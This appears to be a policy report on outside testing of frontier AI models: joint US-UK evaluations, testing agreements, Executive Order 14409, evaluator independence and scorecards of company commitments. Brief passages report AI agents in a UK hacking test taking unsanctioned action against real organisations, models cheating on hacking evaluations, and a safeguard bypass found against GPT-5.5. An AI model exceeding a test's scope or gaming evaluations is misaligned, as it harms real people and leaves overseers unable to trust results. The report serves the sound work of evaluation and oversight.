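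Staff first ran the model on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that made it seem less capable than it was. They fixed the faults they found and then ran the full set of tasks. Some faults remained, so they repeated the whole process.

To test hacking ability, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from competitions in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Each model made ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. Experts from the institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, then read records of the attempts.

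| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40 challenges: solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US, same challenges: average success on a single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK, "technical non-expert" challenges: solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK, "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges: solved at least once in ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

In the American test, o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges and the next best model solved 14. By the institutes' method of calculating uncertainty, o1's score of 45 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a lead of four challenges is weak evidence that o1 was better.

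The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 did no better than the best comparison model at either of these levels. There is good reason to have two testers with different questions, because a government might have thought o1 was a step forward in hacking if it had only the American results, or the opposite if it had only the British ones.

The scores may also have understated what o1 could do. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble using tools, and they spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. That version also lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public release, so the institutes could not measure how well the released version would resist misuse. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

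### When the test itself causes harm

More capable models have made testing riskier. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine hacking evaluation in networks built to resemble real ones. On 3 August it told OpenAI that some models had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* acknowledges that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says it has more work to do.

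A testing agreement now needs a clause about accidents that states who can stop a test, how soon the testers must tell the company and any victims, and who pays for the damage. The company should have duties as well, because it may know from its own tests that a model tends to leave its test environment.

Models can also cheat on tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may seem better at hacking than it is, so testers have to read what it did as well as count its successes.

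### Reporting the findings and deciding on release

Testers normally tell the company first, so that it can fix problems before attackers hear of them. The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. They published their report on 18 December, 13 days after the release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but did not include the results.

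A short delay in publishing is reasonable if the findings would help an attacker. Otherwise the government and the company could agree to publish a summary on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model.

The company still decides whether to release the model, whatever the testers find. In 2026, however, other parts of the US government pressured companies to limit their releases.

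### How the agreements changed

Companies and governments first agreed, in general terms, on testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Ten countries and the EU took part, with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records that participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment and that developers and governments share responsibility for safety. They did not specify how much access testers would get, or when.

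The statement gave each government a role in ensuring that outsiders tested models developed in its own country. Other governments would help "as appropriate", and officials planned to share results, when it was safe, with countries where the model would be sold. Since most frontier developers are American, this gave the US the leading role, even though the summit and the first testing institute were British.

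In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. The next month the British institute said it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Its statement is consistent with reports that three of the four major developers had not given it the early access it wanted.

The August 2024 agreements between the US institute and OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. The institute would have access to major new models before and after release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. Both companies signed while Biden's executive order on AI was still in force.

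On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

The purpose of the testing had narrowed. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety improvements and help from the British institute, AISI. The 2026 announcement focused on national security and listed a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims. It did not mention Britain, although AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day.

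The new agreements also gave other parts of the US government a larger role. Their specialists can join the tests and give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among those involved. The taskforce brings in knowledge that a small institute lacks, but a company that shares an unreleased model with CAISI may also be sharing it with intelligence officials.

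### Executive Order 14409

A month later Trump signed the order that gave those intelligence officials a leading role. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first task was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

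Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it a company could:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks

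The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners rather than the public release. If the government receives a model on 1 September, partners could get it in October and the public in November, so officials would have had access for two months before the public launch. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so giving the government only three days would also fit the wording.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale advised clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers would still decide when to release a model and that the government would have no veto.

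Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, he warned companies: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company also has no way to see or contest the test behind the label. The objection is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can use like any other customer, because the agency would normally need the company's help to test an unreleased model.

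A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

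Sacks's point matters for a voluntary scheme, because companies will avoid a programme that costs them three months of sales. But the shorter period leaves little time to fix a serious fault and retest the model. A better compromise might be a 30-day period that the two sides extend if the testers find something serious.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not say what was in it, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The administration had not published it as of 10 September. WilmerHale had expected hard negotiations over which materials companies would hand over, how the government would protect model weights and who else would see them. Without the text, the public cannot tell how those negotiations ended.

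| | Bletchley statement, 2023 | US agreements, 2024 | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | The next generation of frontier models | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models above a classified hacking threshold |
| **When** | Before and after deployment | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
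| **Main concern** | National security, safety and harm to society | Capabilities and safety risks | National security | Hacking |
| **Other governments** | Would receive results where this was safe | Britain would help with feedback to companies | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned |

### Pressure outside the framework

In June 2026, while the framework was still unfinished, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

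Two White House offices made that request, whereas the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. AI companies were unsure who was in charge, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

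A company that agreed to tests on the understanding that it would control its own release might reasonably feel misled, and might share less next time. The administration could reduce this problem by naming one office that can ask for a delay and publishing its grounds for doing so. Officials could still act in an emergency, and companies would know in advance what a bad test result might lead to.

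### The request to test before Britain

On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Politico report.

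A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared their models with partners. The official added that the developers are American and that the government had treated every new frontier model this way. If so, the policy was fairly new, since the two countries had tested o1 together in 2024.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, did not give it to AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

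There is a case for the American position. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is dangerous until those flaws are repaired, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. The Bletchley statement had also given governments a particular role in testing models developed in their own countries. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they stay exposed for longer if AISI has to wait. The wait also deprives the company of a second set of tests that might have caught something the Americans missed.

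On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The dispute lasted less than three weeks in public, but it exposed the dependence of Britain's AISI on the goodwill of both the companies and their home government. The two institutes' 2024 agreement to share access did not prevent the request. A country that relies on foreign developers would do better to get a written promise from the developers' government that both countries can test at the same time, or at least that the second tester will wait no more than a fixed number of days.

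### Telling the government about a discovery

Companies can also discover dangerous capabilities through their own tests. Breaking Defense reported that when Anthropic discovered how good Mythos was at hacking, it delayed the release and gave a preview version to 150 leading cyber defenders. It hoped they could fix the flaws the model found before criminals and foreign governments learned of them.

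Order 14409 does not require a company to tell the government about such a discovery. It did set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies can voluntarily help the government find, check and repair software flaws. This suits flaws that a program's maker can patch, but a weakness in a common encryption method would take longer to deal with because many organisations would have to replace the method in their own systems.

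If a company's unreleased model found a weakness of that kind, the company would probably be right to tell the government before the public, since publishing the details would help attackers before anyone could switch to something safer. But outsiders would then have to trust the company and a few officials to judge how urgent the problem was. The NSA would also have mixed incentives, because it protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, which a secret weakness could make easier.

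Testing agreements could settle in advance what a company should report from its own tests, which office should receive the report and how quickly allied governments should hear about it. Without such terms, a company has to decide these things itself during a crisis, and a less careful company might publish its results before reporting them.

### What goes wrong

Late access causes problems even when a company cooperates. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. A company could avoid this by giving testers the release version several days before launch and agreeing to a retest after any major repair.

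Testing for only some dangers can give false reassurance. Order 14409 covers models that are good at hacking, so it would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's separate agreements may fill part of that gap, but only for companies that have signed one.

Officials have also told companies they plan to review only closed models, which run on their developers' own systems, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The strongest models are closed, so starting with them is sensible if testers are scarce. But testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

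Even a thorough test may have no effect on the release. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days after it went on sale and shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed every step in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

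Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The decision may have been defensible, because the best American models got much further on average and the simulated network had no active defenders. But Moonshot did not have to respond to the findings, and neither government could make it delay the release.

Companies that sign testing agreements could at least promise to answer every serious finding in writing before release. For each finding, the company would state whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it later or accepted the risk, and name the executive who made that decision. The testers could then publish the number of findings in each category without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The company would still control the release, but its written answers would show that it had been warned.

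## Keeping the testers independent of companies and politicians

Test results are useful only if the testers were free to report what they found. Testers can lose that freedom even if nobody orders them to change a result, because they depend on others for access, money, staff, permission to publish and protection from angry politicians.

| What testers depend on | How it can distort their work | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
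|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and records | They go easy on a company so that it will let them back in | A law or contract that fixes access for several years and sends disputes to a third party | More people hold the company's secrets, and it may share nothing beyond the terms |
| Money | The payer can drop them after a harsh report | A fund that every company pays into and none controls | The levy needs legislation, and somebody has to run the fund |
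| Staff | They hope to work for the company one day, or already think as it does | A waiting period before changing sides, a ban on owning shares, and recruits from other fields | Fewer people qualify, and they cost more |
| Permission to publish | A company or minister removes the awkward part | A right to publish conclusions, with every cut marked and explained | Some trade secrets may leak |
| Political protection | Officials soften a result that embarrasses the government | A director with a fixed term who reports to the legislature | Ministers answer for a body they cannot direct, and may fund it less |

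Removing one kind of dependence often increases another. Testers funded by taxpayers can work without pleasing companies but still have to please ministers. A charity funded by donations can avoid both pressures, but critics will then scrutinize its donors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk.

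### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, the American testing centre, has little protection from politicians. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

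CAISI also has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

A month before the AP report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

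A test result could make either manager's policies look bad. Cairncross's office made the September request that kept new American models from Britain's AISI, and Kratsios had told the Delhi summit that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies. Critics told AP they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. The centre publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot check whether this is happening.

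Others told AP that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable argument, since CAISSI receives only $10 million a year. The White House also made several of 2026's main decisions about model releases, so an independent tester would not be very useful if nobody there listened to it.

The White House did not answer AP's questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". The statement did not cover who can change or withhold a test result. The administration could keep the centre close to the White House and still reassure critics by having it publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, and the number it withholds on security grounds.

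### AISI and its ministry

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in the country. It is not obviously better protected from politics than CAISI. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name and emphasis by announcing it at a conference.

AISI has far more money, however. AP puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, enough to write its own tests instead of relying on a company's. But it still depends on a minister for its budget, so the money does not protect it from political pressure.

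The change from "safety" to "security" in AISI's name narrowed its scope somewhat. The government said in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Effects on society had been one of AISI's four original testing topics. The core of its testing, on weapons, hacking and autonomous systems, continued.

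The American renaming of 2025 changed more, because it came with a new duty to defend American developers against foreign regulation. That duty gives the testers themselves a reason to prefer flattering results. In Britain, other officials in the same department are responsible for attracting investment. The conflict there is weaker because AISI's staff don't have to promote the companies they test.

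### When the government is also a customer

Buying AI gives a government another stake in test results. A ministry that relies on a model will not want to hear that it is unsafe, while one in a dispute with its supplier may be too eager for evidence of problems.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

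The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Armed forces have good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a tool during an operation. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said. The company also has a practical point in its favor, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere without declaring the supplier a danger.

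The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither ruling cancels the other, because they concern separate designations.

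The appeals court's reasoning could cause problems for safety testing. The Pentagon was worried about a company's control over its model, but companies need that control to fix the faults testers find. Companies may also hesitate to share unreleased models with CAISI when Defense Department specialists can join its tests.

A written rule could bar purchasing officials from the test team and forbid the use of test findings in contract disputes. The military would then have to test again before buying a model, which is slower and more expensive. An exception for immediate threats to life would be sensible.

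### Who pays private evaluators

Under the September 2026 accord, companies find their own outside auditors. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture eleven days before signing the accord. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. If spread evenly, their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, 40 times CAISSI's budget. Not all of it will go on testing Anthropic's models, but private evaluation could soon far exceed the government's.

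Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, which a small evaluator might not be. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damning report on a popular model could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledged that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

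Whoever pays for an evaluation can influence the report without asking for changes. Suppose an evaluator earns $3 million a year from one company and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10 percent to 50 percent. Its managers know before they start that writing such a report would reduce the evaluator's expected revenue by $1.2 million a year.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

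### What embedded evaluators may publish

*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

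Evaluators' right to publish had been in dispute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that embedded staff might carry secrets to their rivals.

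The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both would protect secrets, but engineers may speak less frankly when a colleague is watching. Under the ban, if each of the six companies in the accord needed its own team of six, the companies would together need 36 specialists from a very small profession, and no evaluator could compare one company's safeguards with another's.

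The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

METR's first reports under the new access show how one compromise worked. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

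Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government could go further by requiring the company to let a security-cleared official read the full version. The official could then say whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the danger of AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition of that section, METR found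 that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened a major release or a share sale.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also rely on a company's own staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

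The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

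Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the investigation's evidence. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person shared them with a trusted evaluator. But whatever OpenAI intended, other employees may now decide it is safest to say little to evaluators.

An evaluation agreement could reduce that risk by stating which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and through which channels. It could also protect employees from discipline for honest answers given through those channels. The company would lose some control over its information and would need to train staff on the rules before the evaluators arrive.

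### A fund that companies cannot control

Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the company that pays from the people who choose the evaluator. They focus on *independent verification organisations*, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues would have the system work roughly as follows:

1. A law makes companies pay into a common fund, with fees that reflect the amount and difficulty of the evaluation work.
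2. A fund administrator, governed by neither companies nor evaluators, invites bids. Each bidder submits a plan that names the system version, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
3. A committee picks the evaluator. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but cannot choose a friendlier one.
4. If the company refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company cannot pass by withholding records.
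5. The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of work. Payment does not depend on a favourable result or on the number of faults found.
6. The company and an oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the evaluator checked, the overall result and its limits.

Parts of this system have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992, and listed companies pay a levy for the board that oversees auditors. The proposal goes further than accounting does, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, is a weaker model. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

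The plan would also bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares, and bar their organisations from selling that company advice. These rules would not cover a consultancy that earns money by helping other businesses use the model it evaluates.

Shared beliefs are harder to regulate. Many evaluators move in the same professional and social circles as company staff and have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and call for more research on them. Hiring evaluators from medicine, security or consumer protection would probably help, though they would need time to learn how the models work.

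Kalkar and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophic risk. They want evaluators to examine AI in use, since the same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent evaluation. This would cover harms already happening, but it would spread the few available evaluators over far more organisations. Starting with the few frontier companies seems more practical, because they can afford the fees and their models are used in many other products.

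The largest obstacle is that most of the institutions in the plan do not exist. Whoever appoints the fund's administrator would also be a new target for lobbying, so the appointments would need the same protection from political pressure as a government tester. All four authors work for organisations involved in evaluating AI, some of which could gain from a compulsory system. Legislators should therefore ask others to check the costs, though these ties do not make the proposal wrong.

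### Who controls the equipment

Testers with secure funding and freedom to publish may still need someone else's computers to run a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *design authority*, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

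Adan and colleagues first studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed its own study and ran it on grant-funded computing, so it was highly independent. The African researchers behind AfroBench, a test covering 64 languages, also controlled the design, but they relied on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI, so their independence was rated as partial. Across the sample, controlling the design alone never gave a project more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

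Adan and colleagues then examined whether the same division appears among richer countries. The international network of AI safety institutes had published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded each institute's documented role in each exercise, for a total of 29 roles. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. The table counts only the exercises in which an institute had a documented role.

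| Institutes | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

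In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from checking and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. Singapore, however, ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. National income does not fully explain which institutes ran models, because Canada is a rich country and has no record of running one either.

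The division of work may have affected quality, though the records cannot show that it caused the scoring errors. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of results, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools.

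The study relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's; the first names only its three leaders. Kenya and Canada may also have preferred to specialise in languages. The table is therefore better evidence of who controlled the exercises than of which institutes could have run one.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and have the right to publish separately and reuse the tools afterwards. This would cost more, since several institutes would need computing power for the same tests, and more copies of a sensitive model would increase the risk of a leak. A network could begin with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

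The main tests in the first exercise and the multilingual part of the second used open-weight models, so the models' developers could not easily withdraw access. Britain's strong position in the table is therefore little evidence of how independent it is when it tests closed models, because it needs the developer's permission to test those.

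## Checking whether companies kept their commitments

Outsiders checking whether a company kept its promises to a government usually have to rely on what the company has published, because they have no access to its models or records. The usual method is a scorecard, which breaks each promise into small questions and counts the answers.

The fullest example is the study by Wang and colleagues of the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. It covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The scores are based on what each company had made public by 31 December 2024, so they are two years out of date.

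### Building a scorecard

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven for each, using wording from the White House text. For example, the promise to "prioritise research on societal risks" is too broad to score directly, so they split it into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scores one or zero on each indicator. This loses some detail, since a token programme can earn the same point as a large one, but two scorers are more likely to agree on a yes or no than on a mark out of ten.

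The next step is to decide what counts as evidence, preferably before looking at any company, so that nobody can adjust the rules to favour one. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had disclosed, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They refined their criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. Some of the resulting decisions were strict. Adobe pays outsiders who find security flaws, but they did not count this as external red-teaming. Amazon described tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but it got no point for covering all the risks on the White House's list because it disclosed no tests of whether its models could copy themselves.

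To find evidence, the researchers collected each company's main documents and then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each indicator. They read the sources it returned instead of relying on its answers. Asking the same questions about every company makes it less likely that the famous ones get a more thorough search.

Two researchers then independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. On average, the researchers disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

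Companies should see their draft scores before publication, a step that Wang and colleagues do not describe. This would help catch documents that the scorers missed, which is a risk because companies often take pages down or make them hard to find on their websites. A scorer could give companies two weeks to reply, accept only documents that the public can read, and list every score that changed as a result. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä took a different approach for MIT Technology Review. She asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their promises, and six replied. Asking can reveal things that a search would miss, but the answers are still the companies' own accounts.

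The last step is to publish every score and the reason for it. Wang and colleagues did this for all 480 of their scores, so companies can dispute individual scores and critics can recalculate the totals.

### What the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

The sixteen companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

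| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Let users know when AI made the content | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Help outsiders find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
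| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The 92 percent for labelling AI content is misleadingly high. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically, since they had nothing to label. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Marking those four indicators "not applicable" and leaving them out of the total would have been fairer. Anthropic would then have had 20 points out of 26, or 77 percent instead of 80.

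The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The summary gives an average of 17 percent, with eleven companies, including Palantir, scoring zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies on zero. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment either way.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. This is plausible, especially since the White House had negotiated the text with the July signatories.

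Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could also explain the scores. Its six members were the six highest scorers, and they included every early signatory except Inflection. Membership itself could earn a company two points, because the scorers counted it as evidence of sharing information. Having more staff to write reports could also have helped, and there are too few companies to separate these effects from the effect of signing early.

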